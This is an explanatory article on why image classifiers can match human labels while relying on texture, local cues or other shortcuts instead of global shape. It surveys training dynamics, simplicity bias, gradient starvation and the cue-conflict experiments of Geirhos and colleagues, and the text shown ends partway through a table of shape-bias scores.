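# How neural image classifiers' recognition criteria differ from human shape-based criteria, and how to detect the difference

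## Shape, texture and what a classifier learns

Image classification is the task of giving a picture a label, such as "cat", "bus" or "hourglass". The best programs for this are neural networks, which perform long chains of simple arithmetic using a very large set of adjustable numbers called *weights*. People seem to recognize most everyday objects by shape, but a network can arrive at the same labels using other properties, such as surface patterns or a few fragments of contour. The *recognition criterion* of an observer, human or machine, is the set of image properties that determine which label the observer gives. Two observers with different criteria can still agree on nearly every photograph, so the difference is easy to miss.

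### How training works

Training begins with arbitrary weights and a large collection of images that people have already labelled. For each image the network computes a probability for every possible label. A *loss* function then turns the result into one number that measures how wrong it was. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label: a network that gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for a picture of a cat incurs a loss of about 0.11, and one that gives it 0.1 incurs 2.30. Averaged over N training images, the loss is

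L(w) = −(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w)

where xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its label and w stands for all the weights together.

*Gradient descent* lowers the loss step by step. For each weight, it computes how much the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly, then moves every weight a little in the opposite direction: w ← w − η∇L(w), where η sets the step size. *Deep learning* (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015) describes the loss as a hilly landscape over the space of weight values, in which each step goes downhill by the steepest route. The descent heads toward a *minimum*, a setting of the weights at which small changes no longer lower the training loss. The landscape has one dimension per weight and can have many minima. A typical system of the kind *Deep learning* describes has hundreds of millions of weights.

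A low training loss might only mean that the network has memorised its examples. Developers therefore set aside some labelled images as a *held-out test set* and count how many the trained network labels correctly. The test images normally come from the same source as the training images. Neither the loss nor the test accuracy measures how the network reached its answer. If fur identifies the cats in a collection as reliably as their outlines do, the labels alone do not favour the outline.

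Three kinds of network appear often in this research. *Convolutional networks* slide small filters over an image. Their early layers respond to lines and edges, and later layers combine those responses over larger areas. *Vision transformers* cut the image into patches and relate each patch to all the others. *Vision-language models* learn from images paired with text; some match images to captions, and others write answers to questions about an image. Much of the work uses networks trained on *ImageNet*, a collection of photographs whose standard version has more than a million training images in 1,000 categories.

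*Adversarial examples* were an early sign that such networks might not see as people do. These are pictures altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network give the wrong label. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* also describes the converse, in which some large changes to an image leave the network's label unchanged.

### Outline, ear and fur

In a photograph of a cat, the *global shape*, also called configural shape, is the outline together with the arrangement of the head, body, legs and tail. *Local shape* means contour fragments and small parts, such as the pointed contour of one ear, regardless of where they sit in the whole. *Texture* is a repeating surface pattern, such as fur, that stays recognisable in small patches. Cutting the photograph into squares and shuffling them destroys the outline but preserves most of the fur texture, and it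 preserves the ear if the ear falls inside one square. Colour is a further cue, since a ginger cat and a grey one can have the same shape and texture.

Researchers draw these distinctions in roughly the same way. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, define texture as a pattern that repeats consistently within patches of various sizes, as in a honeycomb or a dishrag, and shape as geometric structure that does not repeat. They illustrate the need for a separate category of local shape with an iPod and a comic book, which both have a rectangular silhouette and can be told apart only by the smaller structures inside it. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, likewise count an object's outline and its parts as shape, and fine surface detail and rapid local variation as texture.

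Still, the boundary between shape and texture is not sharp. The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte told Quanta Magazine that one can "think of texture as shape at a fine scale". A single whisker is a contour, for example, but a thousand hairs make a texture. Part of the dispute over whether networks are "texture-biased" is therefore about whether a local feature such as an ear counts as shape or texture. Burgert and colleagues deny that convolutional networks have an inherent bias towards texture, but they find that the networks rely most on local shape, which is still far from a person's grasp of the whole animal.

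### Why psychologists hold that people go by shape

One body of evidence comes from children learning words. In 1988 the psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed young children a small U-shaped object made of blue wood and called it a "dax". They then brought out seven more toys and asked which were daxes. Some had the same shape but were larger, smaller, or made of cloth or sponge, and others had the same size and texture but a different shape. Children tended to extend the word to the objects that matched in shape (Scientific American, *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You're A Dog*). *Competition Between Object Topology and Surface Features* (Kenderla, Kim and Kibbe, 2023) points out that the children accepted a change of size but not a change from a U to an L.

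Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues reviewed thirty years of such experiments in *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation*. They concede that the original sample and statistics would not satisfy a reviewer today, but they judge the effect robust from about the age of two. Around their first birthday, children instead rely heavily on distinctive parts such as duck bills, cat whiskers and car wheels, which is something like a local-shape criterion. The preference for shape also varies with language and subject matter. Two-year-olds learning Japanese attend to both texture and shape when an object has cues that suggest an animal, whereas English learners of that age attend only to shape. The preference is weaker for categories the child already knows well, because it concerns a child's first guess about a new word.

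Experience can teach children early to extend names by shape. In *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002) gave eight 17-month-olds seven weekly play sessions with four made-up names, each attached to two objects that shared only their shape. When later given entirely new names and objects, these children chose the shape match 70% of the time. Eight untrained children chose it 34% of the time, about chance with three objects. In a second experiment, some children handled the same shape-matched pairs without hearing names, and others learned names for categories based on colour or texture. Neither group extended new names by shape above chance. The groups were tiny, but the controls were good, and the results suggest that a person's criterion, like a classifier's, depends on the examples and labels they have encountered.

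The naming task does not establish that children use the arrangement of parts. *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias* points out that a child can succeed without breaking the object into parts or working out how they relate, because the test objects usually have simple shapes and the correct choice is an exact match. Evidence for the use of part arrangement has to come from work on adults.

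Biederman (1987), in *Recognition-by-Components*, proposed that people recognise an object by splitting its image at deep concavities into simple volumes, such as blocks, cylinders and cones, and matching the arrangement of those volumes to memory. Recognition depends heavily on the arrangement, since an arc attached to the side of a cylinder makes a cup, while the same arc across the top makes a pail. To test whether a few parts suffice, Biederman and two colleagues flashed line drawings of objects for a tenth of a second. People named the objects correctly almost 90% of the time even when a drawing showed only three or four of the six or nine components the object needed to look complete.

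Biederman and Ginny Ju then compared line drawings with full-colour photographs of the same objects. People named the photographs 11 milliseconds faster on average, but with an error rate 3.9% higher, so colour and texture gave no overall advantage. Colour photographs gave no special help even with objects like bananas, whose colour is informative. Biederman concluded that surface properties usually play a secondary role when an image is first matched to memory. He limited this claim to isolated objects with definite boundaries and clear edges. People probably identify sand and snow by their surfaces, and recognising a hairbrush or a keyboard may require a description of texture as well as volume.

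Some research suggests that colour and shading help people name objects. *Effect of surface characteristics and style of production on naming and verification* (1991) reports that people named objects faster from monochrome photographs than from line drawings, and fastest from colour photographs, though the advantage was not significant when they only had to confirm a name they had been given. The width and contrast of the drawn lines also affected naming speed, so a comparison of drawings with photographs depends partly on how the drawings were made.

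Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, tested people and three convolutional networks on the same 61 common objects, shown as colour drawings, greyscale drawings and silhouettes. People saw each image for a tenth of a second. They were nearly perfect in colour, slightly worse in greyscale and considerably worse on silhouettes, so an outline alone is often not enough for a person to recognise an object (a silhouette removes the contours inside an object as well as its surface). The networks scored about 80 to 90% in colour, lost some 15% in greyscale and lost a further 30% on silhouettes, but were still far above chance. The networks, which were trained on photographs, had evidently learned a good deal about shape, but this test doesn't show whether shape decides their answer when other cues are present.

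The psychological case is that people can usually recognize bounded everyday objects by shape alone and usually give shape priority over surface features, and that much of what "shape" means is the arrangement of parts. This is compatible with people also using surface features.

### Equal accuracy does not show equal criteria

Suppose two observers each mislabel 100 of 1,000 test images. Their accuracy is 90% whether they mislabel the same images or entirely different ones, so the number of images that exactly one observer gets right could be anything from 0 to 200. To measure how far the mistakes overlap, researchers use *error consistency*, the agreement between two observers on which images they get right, corrected for the agreement that their accuracies alone would produce by chance (a statistic known as Cohen's kappa).

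Even perfect agreement with human labels on a test set would not show which criterion a classifier uses. If every cat in the set has a cat's outline and a cat's fur, a rule based on outline and a rule based on fur give the same answers. Distinguishing them requires images with only one of the two features, such as a hairless cat or a fur cushion.

Evidence from current models supports this argument. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models, from older image encoders to large commercial systems, on 80 silhouettes and compared their answers with published responses from ten people. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those 34 had error patterns that matched people's as well as people's matched one another's. The other 30 reached a median of 78% of the human level of consistency. The four, led by Claude Opus 4.6, show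 that high accuracy and human-like errors can occur together, but the study shows that neither can be inferred from the other. Because silhouettes contain no surface pattern, a preference for texture over shape cannot fully explain the mismatch.

Other recent comparisons reach similar conclusions. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026), a study of distorted photographs, reports that one person's mistake on an image predicts another person's response better than it predicts any model's. The paper infers that people share visual features with each other more than with networks. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a trade-off between a network's accuracy on ImageNet and its alignment with the image features that matter to people. In its test of how observers use those features, the ordinary network that came closest to human decisions got only 63.0% of ImageNet right.

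### Three questions

Many settings of a classifier's weights can fit the same labelled photographs, and some may implement a *shortcut*, a rule that works on the training distribution but fails when an incidental correlation breaks. Recognizing cats by their fur would be a shortcut if all the cats in the training photographs had fur but those in later photographs did not.

One way to detect a mismatch with the human criterion is to use *cue-conflict* images, which take their shape from one class and their texture from another. Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested people and standard networks on such images, including a cat with elephant skin, and found that people followed the shape while the networks followed the texture. In machine vision, *shape bias* is the share of shape choices among all shape or texture choices on these images; people score 0.96, according to *Low-Pass Filtering Improves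 Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026). Another way is to suppress a cue and measure *reliance*, the amount by which accuracy falls without it. The two methods can give different results. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) argues that cue-conflict images show which cue dominates when cues disagree, but not how much ordinary recognition depends on each. Researchers also compare errors image by image and draw *attribution maps*, heatmaps of how much each region of an image contributed to a network's decision.

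A mismatch between a classifier's criteria and human ones may do no harm as long as new images resemble the training images. It becomes a problem with *out-of-distribution* images, which come from a source that differs systematically from the training data. For example, a network that has learned to classify X-rays by a hospital's markings instead of the lungs may fail on scans from elsewhere.

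## How training can settle on a criterion people do not use

When shape and texture predict the training labels equally well, which one the network learns to use depends on factors such as the starting weights, the scale of each cue in the input, and how the loss treats images that the network already classifies well. A classifier with two weights is enough to show how.

### An example with two weights

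Suppose each image reduces to two numbers, a shape s and a texture t. Cats have s = +1 and t = +3, and elephants have s = −1 and t = −3, so either number identifies the animal. The classifier computes the score w₁s + w₂t and answers "cat" if it is positive and "elephant" if it is negative. The *margin* is the score times the correct label (+1 for cats, −1 for elephants). It is positive when the answer is right and larger when the classifier is more confident. Here every training image has margin w₁ + 3w₂. The table compares three settings of the weights, using a conflict image with a cat's shape and an elephant's skin (s = +1, t = −3).

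| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Margin on every training image | Score on the conflict image | Length of the weight vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| (0, 1/3) | 1 | −1 | 0.33 |
| (0.1, 0.3) | 1 | −0.8 | 0.32 |

All three settings give the same answers on the training images and on held-out test images from the same source. But on the conflict image, (1, 0) gives "cat" and the other two give "elephant".

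With two classes, the loss on an image with margin m is the *logistic loss*, log(1 + e^(−m)). Its gradient with respect to (w₁, w₂) is −(1, 3)/(1 + e^m). The denominator affects only the length of each step, so gradient descent from (0, 0) gives weights (k, 3k), with k positive, after every step. The conflict image then scores k − 9k = −8k, which is always negative. Texture determines the predicted class only because its values are larger, so a change in w₂ moves the score three times as far as the same change in w₁. If texture took the values ±a, the conflict score would be k(1 − a²), and texture would determine the class for any a above 1.

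The loss in the example approaches zero but has no minimum, because doubling any weights that classify the training images correctly raises the margin and lowers the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this for separable data in general, where the weights grow without limit but their direction converges. The table therefore compares solutions of equal margin. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that for a linear classifier the limiting direction is that of the *max-margin* solution, the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. In the table, this solution is (0.1, 0.3).

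The starting point also matters, at least for a while. Starting from (0.9, −0.3), where the margin is zero, the same descent passes through (1, 0), a pure shape classifier. If descent continues, texture outweighs shape once the margin exceeds 2.25. Soudry and colleagues found that convergence to the limiting direction is very slow, so training can end long before the classifier reaches it.

A real training set usually contains a few exceptions to a shortcut such as fur, for example a hairless cat. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied a linear model with one cue that always matched the label, a shortcut ten times as large that matched it 90% of the time, and 298 inputs of pure noise. The model classified all 1,000 training examples correctly, but got fewer than 40% right on a test set where the shortcut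 matched the label only 10% of the time. Because the shortcut was so large, a small weight on it was enough to classify most training examples by a wide margin, and the noise let the model memorise the rest. Puli and colleagues proved that, with a large enough shortcut and enough noise inputs, the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the perfect cue.

Their remedy is a loss that favours equal margins on all examples, which only the perfect cue can produce in their setting. It would not help in the two-weight example, because all three solutions already have equal margins. The remedy works only if the correlation fails in some training images.

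### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. They give the example of an epidemic in which infections initially grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine this difference but not β or D individually, so two models can fit the counts equally well yet forecast peaks that are orders of magnitude apart. In the same way, the images in the two-weight example constrain only the sum w₁ + 3w₂.

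D'Amour and colleagues tested for underspecification by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. Their accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On severely pixelated versions of the images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, over twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on corrupted ones.

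The team also used ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar kinds of object in varied positions and settings. Two copies gave different labels to 50.9% of these pictures on average, against 24.5% for ImageNet pictures of the same classes. Some of that increase is expected, because the copies got only 26% of ObjectNet right and there are many ways to be wrong. A permutation test gave better evidence, showing that the copies' accuracies on ObjectNet differed by more than randomly scattered errors would produce (p = 0.002), while their accuracies on ImageNet did not (p = 0.20). A larger network that was first trained on a much bigger collection showed the same pattern.

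If the defects came only from training data that rewarded a bad cue, all the copies should have had the same ones. They did not, so part of a network's behaviour on unusual images depends on chance during training. But the copies' overall accuracy on ObjectNet varied by only about 0.2 points, so changing the seed affected which pictures a network got wrong far more than how many. Random seeds can explain why identically trained networks differ from one another, but not why so many networks differ from people in the same direction. These tests also did not measure which cue each copy used.

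### Simplicity bias

One possible reason for a common direction is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of training to produce simple functions even when more complex ones would fit. Researchers have often considered this bias beneficial. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) cites many studies linking it to networks' success on new data, including evidence that networks tend to compute simple functions even before training.

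Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied the harms of simplicity bias in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from that cue. The boundary needs only one piece if all the positive examples lie above zero and all the negative ones below, but it needs four if the two classes alternate in five bands along a line.

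Researchers trained several kinds of network on data with one simple cue and 49 complex, five-band cues, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To find out which cues a network used, they shuffled a cue's values among the test examples, breaking its link to the label. Shuffling the simple cue reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all 49 complex cues made no difference. When the researchers removed the simple cue from the training data, the same networks learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy. The networks could therefore learn the complex cues, but did not do so when an easier cue was present.

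The result held for images. Shah and colleagues stacked handwritten digits on small photographs, with a zero above every car and a one above every truck. Four standard image networks classified the pairs entirely by the digit, and exchanging the photographs had no effect. One of the four, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs. In another test, with artificial data, the simple cue predicted only 95% of the labels, while each complex cue predicted all of them. The networks still used only the simple cue, and their test accuracy stayed at about 95%.

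The team also proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer. When a linear cue and a three-band cue predict the label equally well, gradient descent puts a large weight on the linear cue and leaves the weight on the three-band cue close to its starting value.

How far this carries over to ordinary photographs is uncertain, because nobody can count the straight pieces that "fur" or "the outline of a cat" requires. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, observe that the earlier demonstrations used semi-synthetic data for this reason. They define the bias rigorously and show that it occurs under that definition, but again only for networks with one hidden layer.

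*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) reviews evidence that networks learn the statistics of their data in order of complexity: first the average of each class, then the covariances, and later the higher-order patterns. It suggests that the bias could be towards very frequent patterns rather than simple ones, and that nature or data collection could make the simple patterns common. A bias towards frequent patterns would fit a preference for texture, since a patch of fur repeats many times across a cat and the outline occurs once. It would also mean that the choice of photographs matters more than the network.

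*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of cue as a compression problem. To send someone the labels of n images they already have, you could send a rule, plus corrections for the images on which it fails. The message's total length is roughly K + nc, where K is the length of the rule and c is the average length of the corrections per image. A short, crude rule minimises this total when n is small, but a longer, more accurate rule does so when n is large. In experiments on a semi-synthetic benchmark, the features that networks learned as n grew followed the same path as those of an optimal compressor. More data can therefore eliminate a trivial shortcut, but it can also make a complex, unreliable cue worth learning. If shape and texture predict the labels equally well, whichever has the shorter rule gives the shorter message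 at any n.

The experiment with the 95% cue does not fit this theory well. Shah and colleagues had enough data for their networks to learn the perfect cues in isolation, yet the networks did not switch to them from the 95% cue. Perhaps switching to a cue takes more data than learning it in isolation, or perhaps gradient descent sometimes falls well short of the best compression.

### Gradient starvation

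*Gradient starvation* is one proposed mechanism for simplicity bias. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. With the logistic loss, an image's contribution to the gradient is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the image's margin. This factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.27 at a margin of 1, and 0.007 at a margin of 5. Once texture has given an image a large margin, the image therefore contributes almost nothing to the growth of the shape weight. In the two-weight example, the shape weight is only 0.5 when the margin reaches 5. Without texture, it would have to grow to 5 to produce the same margin.

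Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned this into a definition. Let s₁ be the strength of feature 1 in the training data, as the untrained network registers it, and let z₂* be the trained network's response to feature 2. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0,

that is, if making feature 1 stronger leaves the trained network less responsive to feature 2. They proved that this happens when two features are coupled and feature 1 is the stronger. The proof assumes a network so wide that its output is approximately a linear function of its weights. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out a gap between the name and the result: Pezeshki and colleagues do not explicitly show the gradients shrinking as training goes on.

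Pezeshki and colleagues showed this effect by training a two-layer network to separate two crescents of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both axes. When they moved the points slightly, so that a line could just separate them, the network learned a straight boundary that passed very close to the points and ignored the vertical axis. Longer training, common regularisers and a different architecture did not restore the curved boundary.

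"Gradient Starvation: A Learning Proclivity in Neural Networks" also reports an experiment with coloured handwritten digits, where the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9. The colour matched the label in 80 to 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images. A network with ordinary training scored 23.7% on the test. Adding a penalty on large outputs, called *spectral decoupling*, raised the score to 68.4%, although the penalty was tuned on the test environment, as is usual for this benchmark. The penalised network learned the digits' shapes as well as their colour. The experiment is weaker evidence for starvation than it seems, because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them and colour was the better cue in training.

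Their experiment with photographs of celebrities avoids that problem because the task was to name hair colour, which is visible in the picture. Under 1% of the training images showed blond men. Ordinary training reached 94.6% accuracy overall but only 40.4% on the group with the lowest accuracy. A variant of the penalty with four tuned settings raised the lowest group accuracy to 83.2% but lowered overall accuracy by three points.

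Training does not always lead a classifier to rely on texture. Starvation, in which learning one cue suppresses the learning of others, favors whichever cue the classifier learns first. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* describes this happening with coarse, gradual variation across an image, which suppresses the learning of fine detail, including much of the texture.

### How easy a cue is to extract, and how well it predicts

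Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, showed untrained networks images of coloured, textured shapes and tested how well a linear readout could recover each property from the networks' activity. Colour was the easiest to recover, followed by shape and then texture. They then trained networks on images in which two properties both predicted the label perfectly. The networks came to represent colour more strongly than shape, and shape more strongly than texture, matching the order before training. Sometimes the less strongly represented property became harder to recover than it had been before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly. Shape therefore had a head start over texture in these images, and any account of texture bias has to explain why photographs would be different.

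They also tested whether a network would use an easy cue over a more reliable one, using strings of 32 binary digits. The easy cue could be computed from a weighted sum of the digits. The hard cue required an exclusive-or, which depends on a combination of digits and can't be computed from a weighted sum. Although the hard cue matched the label 90% of the time, a five-layer network used the easy cue more once that cue matched the label 80% of the time.

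Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguished a cue's *predictivity* from its *availability*. Predictivity, ρ, is the probability that the cue's sign matches the label. Availability is how easily a network can extract the cue, which they controlled mainly by multiplying the cue by an amplification factor a. They then compared trained networks' decisions with those of the statistically best classifier for the same data. The networks relied on the amplified cue more than the best classifier did, sometimes even when it was less predictive than the other cue, and this excess was larger in deeper networks.

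In an image, a feature's size can have the same effect as amplification. When the colours of a circle and a square both predicted the label, a convolutional network over-used the larger object, again even when it was less predictive. In composite pictures of birds on land or water, shrinking the background or removing its colour improved recognition of birds in the wrong habitat. A texture that covers a whole object may have a similar advantage over a thin outline.

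Their theory gives a formula for the trade-off between a cue's predictivity and its amplification in wide two-layer networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. The cue with the larger product aμ has more influence, where a is the cue's amplification and μ = √2·erf⁻¹(2ρ − 1) increases with its predictivity ρ. A cue that is right 90% of the time has μ ≈ 1.28, and one that is right 80% of the time has μ ≈ 0.84, so the less predictive cue has more influence when its amplification is more than about 1.5 times as large. The derivation uses several approximations, and the difference between the cues first appears in a ninth derivative, so the theory is a safer guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

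Hermann and colleagues also found almost no such bias in linear models, although the model in the two-weight example is linear and scale decides everything there. The results differ because the data differ. In Hermann and colleagues' data, the two classes overlap, so no weights can classify every example correctly, and the loss reaches its minimum at finite weights. Tripling a cue then just makes its best weight a third as large. In the two-weight example, the classes are perfectly separable, so the loss has no minimum at finite weights, and the scale of the cues determines the direction in which the weights grow.

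In practice, a feature's availability may not be fully independent of how well it predicts the label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that its own measure of a shortcut's availability increased with the shortcut's correlation with the label. A texture may therefore become more available simply because it predicts the class well.

### Are different criteria far apart in weight space?

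In the two-weight example, the loss is constant along the straight line from the texture classifier at (1, 0) to the shape classifier at (0, 1/3), because the margin is always 1. But the classifier's answer on the conflict image flips at the midpoint.

*Mode connectivity* means that a path joins two low-loss settings of a deep network's weights without crossing a region of higher loss. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022), Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues asked whether such paths exist between networks that use different cues. They added a 3 × 3 box to small photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and placed it so that its position indicated the class. A network trained on these pictures used the box. Another, trained on pictures without boxes, used the objects and gave the same answers wherever the box was. Both therefore had low loss on the pictures with boxes.

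Lubana and colleagues easily found curved paths of low loss between the two networks, but the straight path crossed a barrier of higher loss. Some barriers are artefacts, because renumbering a network's hidden units moves its weights without changing what it computes. This barrier remained after the team matched up the units. They conjecture that two minima must use different mechanisms if no straight low-loss path connects them even after such matching. They proved this for a simplified problem with one hidden layer and supported it with experiments in other settings. Minima that use different mechanisms can still be connected by a straight low-loss path, as the linear example shows.

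Because of the barrier, gentle retraining can leave a network relying on a cue that it seems to have stopped using. Lubana and colleagues trained a network on data in which 60% of the pictures contained the informative box, then gently retrained it on 2,500 pictures without boxes. It then classified 75.8% of box-free pictures correctly and seemed to no longer rely on the box. But its accuracy was only 17.5% when a box appeared in a random place, and when the team replaced the photograph under the box, the network gave the answer the box indicated 90.1% of the time. A method that deliberately pushed the weights across a barrier raised accuracy with randomly placed boxes to 73.4%.

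Ordinary training can also end in separate regions, at least for text. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) examined copies of the language network BERT that had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random seeds, yet they fell into two clusters. Loss stayed low along straight paths between copies in the same cluster but rose along paths between the clusters. Networks in one cluster treated a sentence as an unordered set of words, so they may label "the dog scared the cat" as implying "the dog was scared by the cat". Networks in the other cluster were sensitive to syntax, though they used other shortcuts. As training continued, copies near the edge of a cluster sometimes moved to the other one, while those near the centre became more settled.

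Juneja and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on images, which generally found that trained networks share one connected region. The image evidence for separate regions therefore comes from networks that Lubana and colleagues separated using a planted cue. Neither study found separate shape and texture regions among ordinary ImageNet networks.

### Predicting labels without human cues

These mechanisms can do harm because a classifier can score well on the test set without using a human-like criterion, as two experiments from 2019 indicate.

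Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge built networks called *BagNets*, which compute the evidence for each class separately in each small patch of an image. A BagNet then averages this evidence over all the patches, so their arrangement cannot affect the answer. With patches 33 pixels wide, in images of 224 by 224 pixels, a BagNet's five highest-scoring classes included the correct one for 87.6% of ImageNet test photographs. This shows that local cues are enough for high accuracy on ImageNet. Those cues could be shape or texture, since a patch of that size can contain an eye or the tip of an ear as well as fur. The result does not show whether ordinary networks classify in the same way.

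In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues also showed that people cannot see some of the useful cues. They define *non-robust features* as patterns that predict the label in ordinary images but that a tiny, deliberate alteration can reverse. They altered each CIFAR-10 training photograph imperceptibly so that a trained network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it with that class. Most of the labels now looked wrong to a person; a dog might be labelled as a ship, for instance. A new network trained only on these pictures still classified about 63% of ordinary test photographs correctly, where guessing would give 10%. Because the classes were chosen at random, the network could not have learned the labels from the visible objects. It must have learned them from the faint patterns, which also occur in real photographs.

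Simplicity bias may be partly why networks are so easy to fool. In the stacked pictures of Shah and colleagues, small alterations misled a network, and 99.3% of the permitted change fell on the digit. A network that had also used the car or the truck would have been harder to mislead.

### Do networks and brains converge?

An opposing line of research emphasises how alike networks become. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even if their architectures and training data differ. They called this the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. A representation here is the pattern of activity that each input produces inside a network. Two networks have similar representations if they treat the same pairs of images as similar.

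Zirui Chen and Michael Bonner compared many image networks and found that the dimensions of activity that recur across architectures and training tasks were also the ones that best matched brain scans of people looking at photographs. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence among models, and even with the human brain, overwhelming, but adds that researchers disagree about what the representations are converging to.

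How much models converge depends on how convergence is measured. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected similarity scores for chance agreement. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), Gröger's group found that larger models still agree increasingly on which items are near neighbours, but that the upward trend in most measures of overall structure largely disappeared. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can remove the trend because of how it handles the choice of the best-matching layer. They regard global convergence as an open question.

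Systems whose representations have completely converged can still use different recognition criteria. In the two-weight example, all three classifiers have the same representation, the pair (s, t), but weigh its parts differently. Convergence does count against the stronger claim that networks and people extract unrelated information from images. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models, which represented the input alike but reasoned differently. In that study, untrained models were more similar to one another than trained ones were, so some of the similarity must come from shared architecture.

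Similarity scores can also miss a cue. Hermann and Lampinen trained networks to report both the easy and the hard cue in their binary strings. By the usual measure, the networks' representations closely resembled those of networks that had learned only the easy cue. A high score between a network and a brain could likewise reflect a few prominent properties that both represent.

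## Testing shape against texture: conflicting and suppressed cues

Networks with similar representations can use different criteria, so researchers alter images to test which criterion a network uses. Papers using the two main methods, cue conflict and cue suppression, have titles that contradict each other.

### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, first tested convolutional networks (CNNs) and people on silhouettes and edge drawings, and the networks did much worse. But these pictures look quite unlike the photographs the networks were trained on, so the networks might have failed only because the pictures were unfamiliar. The team therefore wanted more natural-looking images in which shape and texture indicated different classes.

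They made these images by *style transfer*, a method from Leon Gatys and colleagues that redraws one picture with the surface of another. It uses a network already trained to recognise objects, in which each filter responds more or less strongly at each position in an image. Starting from a trial picture, the method adjusts the pixels by gradient descent, much as training adjusts weights, to bring two things closer to their targets. The filters' responses at each position should match their responses to a content picture, such as a cat, and their *Gram matrix* should match that of a texture picture, such as elephant skin. The entries of the matrix are

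G_ij = Σₚ Fᵢ(p) Fⱼ(p)

where Fᵢ(p) is the response of filter i at position p. The sum runs over every position, so the matrix records which patterns occur together but not where they occur. The finished image has the contours of the cat, with elephant skin spread over both the cat and the background.

For content, the team collected 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 classes such as bear, bottle, cat, clock and truck. For texture, they collected 48 pictures, three per class. An animal's texture was usually a close-up of its skin or fur. Bottles and clocks have no distinctive surface, so their "texture" was a picture crowded with bottles or clocks. The team replaced any source picture that at least one of the four tested networks misclassified.

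The sources allow 7,680 pairings. The team made 1,280 images, five for each of the 256 combinations of shape class and texture class. The analysis excluded the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same class.

Ten people saw all 1,280 images. Each trial began with a small square for 300 milliseconds, followed by the image for 200 milliseconds and then a burst of visual noise to limit further processing in the brain, since the networks process an image in a single forward pass. Participants had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons. The instructions asked them to "click on the object category that you see", without mentioning shape or texture. The four networks, AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, were all trained on ImageNet, whose 1,000 labels the team mapped onto the same 16 classes.

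The score counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape choices / (shape choices + texture choices)

An observer who answers "dog" to a cat with elephant skin adds nothing to either count. Geirhos and colleagues obtained these scores:

| Observer | Shape choices | Texture choices |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
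| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

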